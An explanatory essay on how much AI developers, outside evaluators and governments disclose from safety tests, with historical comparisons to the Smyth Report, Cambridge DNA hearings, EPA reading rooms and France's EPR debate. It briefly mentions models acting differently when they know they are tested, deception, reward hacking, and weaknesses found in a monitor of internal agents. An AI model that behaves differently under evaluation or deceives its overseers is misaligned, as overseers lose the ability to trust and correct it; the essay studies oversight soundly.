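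Government control did not make these choices more open. According to Emerging Pictures, Anthropic said the authorities had given no detailed public explanation for June's restrictions on Fable and Mythos. Seventy-six cybersecurity experts signed an open letter arguing that it was dangerous to take the best tools from defenders "without a good reason". The government may have had a good reason that it could not publish, but the experts had no way to find out.

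## Who decides what is published from safety tests?

Readers of a developer's safety tests are often in the same position as those experts. Since Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, debate has largely been about what those evaluators may publish.

### Why testers keep questions secret

Some test material is itself dangerous. To find out whether a model can help make a biological weapon, testers have to ask it about making one and check its replies against correct answers. An answer key checked by specialists could help an attacker more than the scattered literature behind it, because the attacker would not have to work out which claims were true.

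The other sound reason for secrecy is contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data and can inflate its score. On a test with four possible answers per question, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest should score about 62.5 per cent. If it memorised 30 per cent of the questions in training, it will score about 74 per cent. On a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which may cost the developer money but puts nobody at risk.

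Publishing test questions can also cause the opposite error, making a model seem safer than it is. A developer could train a model to refuse or fail the published questions without removing the underlying ability, or the model might recognise the test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says earlier work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, showed that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. This error matters more because a dangerous model could pass.

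Some testers avoid publishing dangerous information by asking about related knowledge instead. The best-known example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and academic partners released in 2024. The questions cover knowledge that someone would need before they could develop a weapon, or that closely resembles such knowledge, and the designers removed questions they judged too sensitive. A high score shows that a model knows the background, but not that it could guide a novice past the steps where most people fail.

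Because the WMDP benchmark is public, nothing prevents its questions from ending up in a model's training data. Its designers also used it to measure whether they had removed dangerous knowledge from a model. A developer who keeps training until the score drops may remove the answers to the benchmark's questions without removing much of the dangerous ability.

A tester could publish half of the questions and keep the rest secret. A model that does much better on the published half has probably seen it before, though chance also produces gaps. With 100 questions in each half and a true score of 62.5 per cent, only a gap of about 14 points or more would be convincing. With 400 in each half, 7 points would be enough. Writing 400 good questions on a dangerous subject takes scarce experts a long time, which is one reason testers keep their questions secret.

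### How much developers disclose

Neither reason prevents a developer from publishing how many questions it asked, who wrote them, how it prompted the model and how the model scored. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. These reports were among the most detailed available, so most others probably disclosed less.

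Safety frameworks, in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks, are easier to find. METR listed eight companies that had published one by February 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42. In December it updated its comparison of their shared commitments. Readers can learn from such a comparison what companies have promised, but not whether they kept the promises or what their tests found.

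Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a developer one point for each of 100 items it discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had added new items and new companies between the two editions, so the fall partly reflects a harder test.

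The index also covers much more than safety. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* does not give OpenAI the point for disclosing what it pays for licensed data. OpenAI could have earned the point by stating that its contracts forbade disclosure, which is close to Thompson's demand that officials publish the rule behind a secret. But a developer that explains why it withholds the figure can score as well as one that reveals it. A point for data payments also counts as much as a point for a safety finding.

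The research firm SemiAnalysis counted safety reporting in 31 of 857 releases by Chinese developers in October 2026, or less than 4 per cent. The count gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, so it may exaggerate how little is known about the most capable Chinese systems. It also does not distinguish developers that ran no tests from those that ran tests but did not publish the results.

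Developers, government agencies and independent researchers have different reasons to publish or stay silent, which makes it hard to agree on a common standard. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website, sets out principles meant to apply to all of them, so that readers can compare different evaluators' results.

### Evaluators' terms before September 2026

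*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that other industries already rely on independent auditors, who read confidential information and publish their conclusions, and recommends the same for AI. How much readers can rely on an auditor's conclusions depends on who controls the final text.

OpenAI has used outside testers since GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the tests of GPT-5 included deception, hacking and planning for laboratory work. But the same evaluator could work under quite different rules from one month to the next. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement,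 and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on the tests.

METR stated that condition at the top of the post, so readers could take it into account. A lawyer can judge whether a passage breaks a contract. Communications staff have no special knowledge of whether a passage would help an attacker, so their role suggests that the company was also concerned with how the post would look.

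METR and Redwood Research had closer access to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to the broadcaster CNA, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information.

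Hindustan Times reports METR as saying that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions, so the public knows that something is missing but cannot tell how much it matters.

OpenAI had a strong reason to withhold details, because the researchers had found weaknesses in a system it was still using. It told the researchers that it had since fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when the summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. Verifying the fixes would remove much of the reason for withholding the details, as it does for ordinary software flaws.

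The same two organisations were also investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reports that a planned two-day visit to OpenAI became six days over three visits. The researchers flagged gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The researchers also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received.

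They also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting. Readers can see where text was redacted but not where an author softened a sentence. The worry would have influenced them even if OpenAI had asked for no changes, because METR and Redwood had no right to investigate and would need the next company's permission.

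The researchers also had limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the report's acknowledgement that they had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More days on site might have improved the report as much as fewer redactions would have.

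### The September pledges

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". Neither phrase makes clear whether a company that lets evaluators publish a finding may still remove the evidence for it.

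Evaluators and researchers answered on 18 September with a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They also asked that evaluators be able to speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. They said companies should not own the organisations that evaluate them or do other significant business with them, and should never make payment depend on the findings.

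The signatories accepted that a company could redact material for a limited time to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety. This makes protecting trade secrets as valid a reason for redaction as protecting the public, which is a large concession. Their main safeguard is therefore the time limit, since a design worth hiding from competitors today may be ordinary in a year. They did not propose how long the limit should be.

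More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including Kokotajlo and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories run organisations that hope to do this work, so they had an interest in asking for generous access. That does little to discredit the conditions, because most of them would also restrict the evaluators by making them disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

### The contract talks

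In private, the companies asked for more control than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared findings might reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators would take information to competitors. One proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work, and another was to bar anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at a second one at the same time.

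Another source said the basic difficulty is that an evaluator judging the risk may need the information a company regards as its most valuable intellectual property. For example, a new training method might be why a model outperforms its competitors and also why it has learned to deceive.

Both companies disputed at least part of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve the reports of new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval of the full text, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One source said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators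 had changed by 8 October, so the accounts may describe different weeks of the same negotiation.

Older contracts had already given the companies considerable power. Reuters saw one that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology firms often impose such terms on contractors. Rumman Chowdhury, who advised the American government on AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

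The fear of leaks has some basis. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. An organisation that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target. Strict rules about devices and storage address the risk of theft in a way that contractual bans on publication and control over a report's text do not.

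### METR's terms at Anthropic

The agreement that Anthropic announced on 15 October came closest to the September pledges. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover.

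That right gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because readers who learn that METR thought a redaction unjustified will ask what it hid. The right would be much weaker if METR depended on Anthropic's money, but METR had announced commitments of about $71 million from its funders over the six months to August.

Other evaluators have fewer rights, under a system of three levels that Anthropic is developing.

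| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third, which METR has | Like an employee's | Similar to the second level |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the first level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it wanted approval rights over new evaluators while the two sides established a working relationship, and that it would consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review. A careless paragraph on this subject could do real harm, but that does not seem to be the main reason for the stricter rule, because the danger would remain after the two had worked together.

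In the meantime, Anthropic can approve or reject SecureBio's account of how well Anthropic has assessed one of the most serious risks its models pose. By 5 November, METR's reviews of two other sections of the same report, on the automation of research and on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings, had appeared.

### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The company said evaluators would get access to some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that President Trump and leading AI executives signed in late September.

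The terms vary a good deal, and Apollo and Transluce explained theirs in enough detail to compare. Apollo is investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in training without doing the task as intended.

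| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess those conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
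| Internal models | One of two planned reports covers internal use | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Notable condition | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report |

Apollo's rule against redacting a finding only because it looks bad is better than anything in Transluce's published terms, because it directly addresses embarrassment, the one reason for withholding that no company admits. But embarrassing findings usually contain confidential information too, so OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead. The rule would help most if Apollo challenged doubtful redactions in its report.

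The condition on interviews is harder to judge. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report the statement. An employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, so it is reasonable to ask for corroboration before publication. But the condition also means that OpenAI hears what its staff have told the evaluators, and in a small team it may be able to guess who said it. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest names. If other employees approach Apollo's researchers, the researchers have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under these rules, someone who has seen a monitor fail may well decide to say nothing.

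According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only in-house, but Transluce can publish results only about released models. This is its most serious restriction, because the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the systems that few outsiders can test. The board committee will learn about them from Transluce, which is some protection against a management that ignores bad news, but the committee's members are not obliged to tell anyone else.

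Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Two months earlier, its chief executive had signed the letter calling for that kind of access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. An organisation that accepts poor terms and discloses them may achieve more than one that refuses, provided that readers check what it disclosed. Transluce expects to negotiate a fuller assessment in early 2027.

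The other two agreements also have weaknesses. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was a narrower assessment than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such a sum is some evidence of independence, but it is awkward for a company to criticise a client that may still want to buy it.

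Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge. Other critics agree. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen.

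The disagreement became public again in early December. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the evaluation. Apollo had argued in September that tests of finished models could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A narrow window would therefore undermine Apollo's reason for taking part. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said that evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

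Neither side has named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell where the limit is. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Such a report would still be worth publishing, because the public would learn that it has only OpenAI's assurance on the point. Its value would depend largely on whether readers and regulators understood this or assumed that an evaluation without a bad finding was a good one.

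### Tests inside government

Government reviewers could have the independence that company contracts lack, but the American government has also kept important material to itself. Hashim recounts in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Axios reported that the delay was partly to let officials finish their framework for testing and evaluating models. Hashim thought it was good that the government was acting at all, but noted that it had no defined standards for what made a model safe to release.

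The White House did not publish the framework, though it briefed selected companies on the process that summer. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, asked for the framework to be made public. There is a reasonable case for confidentiality, since the tests may contain hazardous material and a developer that knows the exact questions or passing score can train a model to barely pass.

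This defence is stronger for the tests than for the rest of the framework. Rules on who reviews a model, how long the review takes, what kinds of danger count and whether a company can appeal are as safe to publish as a developer's risk limits. The argument about gaming the tests is also weak when the government has briefed the companies that would be tempted to do it. Secrecy then mainly keeps the rules from the public and from smaller developers that will have to follow them later. The September accord is public and names independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures, but does not say how evaluators should carry it out.

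A study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, shows that governments can also withhold tests for reasons other than danger. In October 2024, researchers spent two days in Arlington, Virginia, attacking AI systems, including a Meta language model and a tool for generating video avatars. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. The exercise also tested NIST's own guidance on AI risk, parts of which some participants found too vague to use.

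NIST wrote a report but had not published it when the magazine WIRED described the study in August 2025. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the agency had held back this and several other AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. Publishing some of the 139 methods before the makers had fixed their systems might have been unsafe, but NIST could have left those out and still told other testers where its guidance had failed.

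### Hazard and commercial interest

The clearest case of redacting information because it was hazardous is the summer pilot at OpenAI, which concerned weaknesses in a working monitoring system. Apollo Research also has its own safety reasons for limiting what it shares. In a statement of its norms, it says that its work may sometimes pose risks if certain people get hold of it, and that it shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical. An evaluator with full editorial control would therefore still withhold some things.

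Commercial interest better explains most of the rest. Reuters' sources said that trade secrets were behind the demands for control in October. Anthropic justified keeping model architecture from METR by the high risk of a leak, but rival developers would probably gain most from one. A leaked design could still be dangerous if it helped someone build a powerful system with weaker safeguards, so safety and commercial motives overlap here. OpenAI cited no hazard as a reason for preventing Transluce from publishing results about internal models. A summary of how often such a model deceived its testers would be of little use to an attacker, though it might embarrass the company or alert competitors to upcoming models.

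The public evidence does not show what kind of information OpenAI redacted from the Hugging Face report. OpenAI called the removed information "nonpublic", which means that the public did not already know it, not that publishing it would cause harm. The label could equally cover an embarrassing email or details that would help an attacker.

SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions. If that rule also covered evaluators' reports, readers could tell the two kinds of redaction apart without seeing the removed text, as long as an independent reviewer could check the reasons. OpenAI's agreement for the summer pilot instead barred the evaluators from disclosing redactions independently. A passage removed from that summary may have been hazardous enough to justify the removal, but an attacker would have learned almost nothing from a note marking where it had been.

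## Can citizens decide well without the hazardous details?

A citizens' assembly has to reach a verdict even if hazardous details are withheld from it, whereas a reader who finds a passage missing from an evaluator's report can suspend judgement. People who want the public to make decisions about AI disagree about whether an assembly can decide well without those details.

Some think citizens can decide well from a summary. Rose would let the public define values and priorities while experts put them into practice and "manage issues beyond public view", such as national security. People deciding whether a risk is worth running need to know how large it is, who bears it and what they get in return. They don't need to know how to cause the harm, just as patients can consent to operations they could not perform.

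Others reply that whoever writes the summary influences the decision, even without lying. An official could describe the chance of a serious accident at a plant as one in 1,000 a year, or as almost 4 per cent over forty years. Both are correct, but the second will probably worry more people. *Dealing With Experts*, a 1977 essay from Science for the People, a movement of politically radical scientists, argued that there is no neutral standpoint in technical disputes, partly because a scientist's career may depend on exploiting a discovery quickly. Under Frazier's proposal for a council to choose AI constitutions, published by Tech Policy Press, much could depend on the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI. It would probably help write the members' briefing, and would also analyse the constitutions on offer and decide when to call the members back.

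### A test for withheld details

The dispute is easier to settle if it is about particular details. For each one, an organiser can ask whether learning it would change a reasonable participant's conclusion.

Suppose members of an assembly would accept a chemical plant if the yearly chance of a serious leak were below 1 in 10,000, and the summary gives it as 1 in 50,000. Drawings of a valve would not change their minds, though a saboteur might want the drawings. But they might change their minds if they learned that the estimate left out sabotage, and an official could tell them this without explaining how to sabotage the plant.

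Withheld details can matter together even if none matters alone. If ten withheld facts each raised the estimate by a fifth, no single one would take it past the members' limit, but all ten would, raising it to about 1 in 8,000. The organiser therefore has to apply the test to everything withheld at once. Even a minor detail can also matter when the vote is close, since changing three minds would reverse a result of 52 to 48.

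As with other judgements about secrets, only someone who has seen the details can apply the test. If that person also wrote the summary, the test offers little protection. The test also depends on who counts as "reasonable", and an official who is sure the plant is safe may regard anyone who would change their mind as unreasonable.

### The Smyth Report

The *Smyth Report* (Groves and Smyth, 1945) gave the public an official account of how the United States had built the atomic bomb, three days after the country dropped its second one. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the early stages of the project, wrote the report, and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the project, wrote the foreword. The Department of Energy quotes a letter from September 1944, almost a year earlier, in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped to run America's wartime research, told the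 Secretary of War that releasing information would be essential after the first use of atomic weapons.

According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the secret sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Hanford and explained the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. In the foreword, Groves said that military security prevented him from telling the full story. He also told readers not to ask anyone connected with the project for more, and warned of severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

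Smyth argued in the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for their nation's policy and need information to exercise it wisely. He did not expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb works, so he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain its potential to everyone else. Many people could then explain the bomb to the public, though they all had to start from the same official report.

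The report came too late to help anyone judge whether to drop the bomb. Citizens could still argue about who should control atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress gave control to a civilian commission. Technical detail remained restricted. A letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly describes physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who worked out the science behind the report and submitted a book about it in 1946. Security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and the physicists agreed to leave out implosion, one way of setting off a bomb.

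Knowing about implosion would probably not have changed anyone's mind about civilian control. But a voter could reasonably want to know how many bombs were in the American arsenal before supporting or opposing the production of more.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

In 1976 Harvard planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two public hearings on the danger to residents. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, the two highest of four levels. The council also created a review board. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute, explains that Massachusetts towns had broad powers to prevent threats to public health.

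In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), city manager James Sullivan explained how he had chosen the board's members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to persuade the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists disagreed about the hazard and few who knew the subject had an open mind. He instead chose nine residents, including a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. Several had medical experience, and one was a specialist in infectious diseases, so the board was far from a random sample of the city.

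The city does not appear to have kept any information from the board. The board's chairman could request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The board could also ask for laboratory plans and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants, but it had no stated power to compel the universities to answer. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, members spent five months cross-examining experts from both sides.

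The board had to advise on whether research at the P3 level might harm public health. Early in 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead under federal guidelines, with extra restrictions. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report in Harvard's student newspaper, describes the most important one, which required researchers at this level to use weakened bacteria that rarely survive outside a laboratory. The board had taken the idea from a University of Michigan study, so its members only had to recognise a good safeguard in other people's reports, without inventing one themselves.

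George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". His praise is good evidence that the members understood the subject, because he disliked their conclusion. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, also praised the board, and his only reservation was that the restrictions would have been strict enough for P4 experiments. The council adopted the recommendations unanimously after the mayor's proposal for a complete ban failed (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology in the City* went beyond the federal rules by requiring the universities' safety committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians.

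The Cambridge case is good evidence that laypeople can judge a technical risk, but much weaker evidence that they can do so from a summary, because the board read original documents, heard critics answer supporters, and could ask for more when an answer seemed inadequate.

### Chemical plants and the reading rooms

American law requires plants that hold large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to estimate what a worst-case accident would do to the surrounding area and to submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the late 1990s the EPA planned to put these results online. The FBI and other agencies objected that this would let people anywhere in the world search anonymously for a target. The EPA left the worst-case sections off its website, but people still had the right to request them in electronic form under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999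 Congress suspended that right for at least a year. It told the President to assess the added risk of terrorism from publishing the data online and the accidents that disclosure might prevent.

The Federal Register's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) contains the resulting rule and the government's reasons for it. To estimate the benefits of disclosure, officials looked at an existing public register of toxic emissions. Factories that newspapers had called the worst polluters had cut their emissions significantly more than others, so officials expected publicity to make chemical plants safer too. Some critics attributed the cuts mainly to economics, technology and other regulations. The risk assessment found that terrorists could choose targets using figures for how far a chemical cloud would travel and how many people were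 in its path.

Officials admitted they could not estimate how many deaths each policy would prevent or cause. They were cautious partly because terrorists could use the data at once, while public pressure would take time to improve safety. Critics pointed out that the country had suffered chemical accidents but no successful attack on a plant. Officials answered that the police had recently stopped two plots and that an attack designed to cause the most damage could be much worse than an accident.

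The government opened 55 reading rooms, according to EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*. Visitors who show photo identification may read the worst-case data for up to ten plants a month and take notes, but they cannot make photocopies. Local emergency committees may show residents the files on nearby plants, and an online tool shows whether an address is in the danger zone of at least one plant. Government officials can get the data for their work, but EPA (2013) warns them of criminal penalties for illegally distributing it.

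Citizens had no vote under this system, but they could use the data to press a company or their local government for changes. The EPA counted only 36 visits to the rooms between 2022 and 2024, and the state and local agencies it had contacted for an earlier review had recorded none. The EPA thinks a website with information on chemical risks has made most visits unnecessary. If so, the rooms now protect little information.

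The ten-plant limit stops anyone from quickly building a searchable database. More than 15,000 plants fell under the rule, so one person would need about 125 years to read every file. But the government's assessment found that a plant's figures are far more useful alongside those of similar plants. Someone who learns that a leak could reach 40,000 people may not be able to tell whether a better design would threaten only 4,000.

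The withheld figures fail the test, because the number of people in danger could easily change a neighbour's mind about a plant. This is a harder case than implosion, since residents need the same figure a terrorist would look for. Supervised reading at least gave residents the original numbers, but the government made them hard to reach and compare.

### The French debate on the EPR

In 2005 France began a public debate on whether the electricity company EDF should build an EPR, a new type of nuclear reactor, at Flamanville in Normandy. A special commission ran the debate and prepared a booklet of participants' contributions. One participant, the anti-nuclear network Sortir du Nucléaire, made a claim about how well the reactor would withstand an aircraft crash. It cited an internal EDF document that the state had classified as a defence secret, and offered to send the document to anyone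 who asked.

Letters in the record of the commission, CPDP EPR, show that its chairman, Jean-Luc Mathieu, first asked the network to change the passage. When it refused, he deleted six lines on 13 September 2005, at the request of the industry ministry's senior defence official. Five environmental organisations protested to the prime minister that the deletion put the debate under that official's control, and asked him to repeal the order that let officials classify nuclear information.

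The CNDP, the national body that oversees public debates, said that the legal duty to hold a full debate conflicted with the legal duty to protect defence secrets. It promised that safety questions would stay open for discussion. Participants who received only a partial answer had a right to know why.

The CNDP also tried to arrange for outside experts to read the secret documents and tell the public whether the official assessments were sound, without revealing the documents' contents. The industry minister rejected the plan on 12 October. CNDP's *Réunion publique de clôture* (2006) records that the five organisations left the debate the next day.

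Six independent experts then suspended their own participation and suggested a narrower plan. They would tell the public how much confidence the secret answers deserved, without redoing the state's assessment. The authorities would approve the questions, the experts' access and the limits of what they could say. The commission responded with public meetings and a working group of officials, companies and independent experts. The group's findings appear in CPDP EPR's *Rapport de restitution du groupe de travail dite « Accès à l'information »* (2006).

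The group agreed that transparency was necessary, but that it was not enough for the holders of information to publish only what they had selected. It made more progress on commercial secrets than on defence secrets. EDF had agreed to let independent scientists examine parts of the reactor's preliminary safety report. But an outside scientist could not have seen defence secrets with a security clearance alone, because access also required a professional need to know.

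The debate was advisory, and Platts' *Government, lawmakers hurt French EPR debate, group chairman says* (2006) reports Mathieu's complaints that the government and parliament had already called for the reactor and that the dispute over confidential information had "polluted" the debate. Soon after the commission's report appeared in April 2006, EDF's board decided to build the reactor, according to the French energy news site Enerzine. The government and parliament's earlier support makes it doubtful that a full answer about aircraft would have changed the outcome.

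The withheld information could still have changed a participant's opinion. People who would accept the reactor only if it could survive the impact of an airliner needed to know whether it could, though not how thick its walls were. The government had a reason to withhold even that yes-or-no answer, because uncertainty may deter an attacker. It would also have to stay silent about strong reactors, since otherwise people could infer that the ones it didn't discuss were weak. The working group could not reconcile this secrecy with an explicit guarantee to the public that the plant would resist a specified attack.

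The debate also lost some of its most trusted participants because of the attempt to protect the secret. In a European survey about radioactive waste cited by CPDP EPR, 48 per cent of French respondents trusted environmental organisations and 43 per cent trusted independent scientists, compared with 14 per cent for the government. EDF published much other material, but the commission found that the public and campaign groups had hardly consulted it.

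### Public exercises on AI

The public exercises on AI held so far seem to have avoided this problem. In the 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, participants used Polis, the software from the Uber consultation in Taiwan, to vote on proposed rules for an AI chatbot's behaviour and suggest others. They did not need confidential test results or details of Anthropic's security to do this.

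One reason may be that the companies control the agenda and can leave out questions that depend on secret information. Chwalisz criticises this control in the speech that DemNext summarised. A person who wants a chatbot to be impartial is unlikely to change their mind after learning how Anthropic protects its weights. But a rule on how much help a chatbot should give with biology depends on what the model can do, and a participant might well change their vote after seeing a dangerous-capability test.

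Later exercises include the Snohomish assembly, a series of panels in Utah, and discussions about the design of AI products that began at Meta and now involve several companies. Rose lists all three but does not mention restricted information in any of them, so they give little idea of how an assembly would handle it. The assembly that Landemore and Tang want on the pace of frontier AI would probably need restricted information from the start.

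### Remedies for an assembly

Organisers could obtain security clearance for some members, who would read the withheld material on behalf of the others. But vetting could exclude some groups more than others. Suppose 30 members of an assembly of 100 have close family abroad, and officials reject half of them but only a tenth of everyone else. People with close family abroad would then make up 19 per cent of the members eligible to read the material, compared with 30 per cent of the assembly. An international assembly would have a worse problem, because members from China and the United States would be unlikely to accept each other's vetting.

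Members with clearance would also struggle to explain their views. The French working group found that people inside the system could see the limits of defence secrecy much more clearly than people outside it, which made discussion between them very difficult. If ten cleared members of an AI assembly opposed the release of a model, the other ninety could follow or ignore them but could not examine their reasons.

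Closed sessions would avoid this division by letting the whole assembly hear the evidence in private. They would also make leaks more likely, because any one of 100 members could reveal something. The evidence might be one-sided too, because perhaps only the developer's staff and government officials would be allowed to present it. In Cambridge the board heard from opponents who knew the subject as well as the supporters did, and outsiders could follow much of the argument. After a closed session, the public would have to accept a verdict without knowing what had persuaded the members.

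An assembly could reduce the bias by letting members read original documents under supervision, as the EPA does in reading rooms. Poor attendance would be less of a problem for an assembly, since the organisers could set aside time for the reading and pay members for it. Members who could not understand a technical report on their own would still need independent help.

That is the strongest reason to appoint an independent expert who can see everything, as the French experts proposed. The expert could apply the test to all the withheld details and tell the assembly whether any might change its verdict. In the invented biology test, for example, the expert could say that the model helped most at the stage where novices usually fail, without naming the stage. This would be more useful than a general assurance that the biology test was sound.

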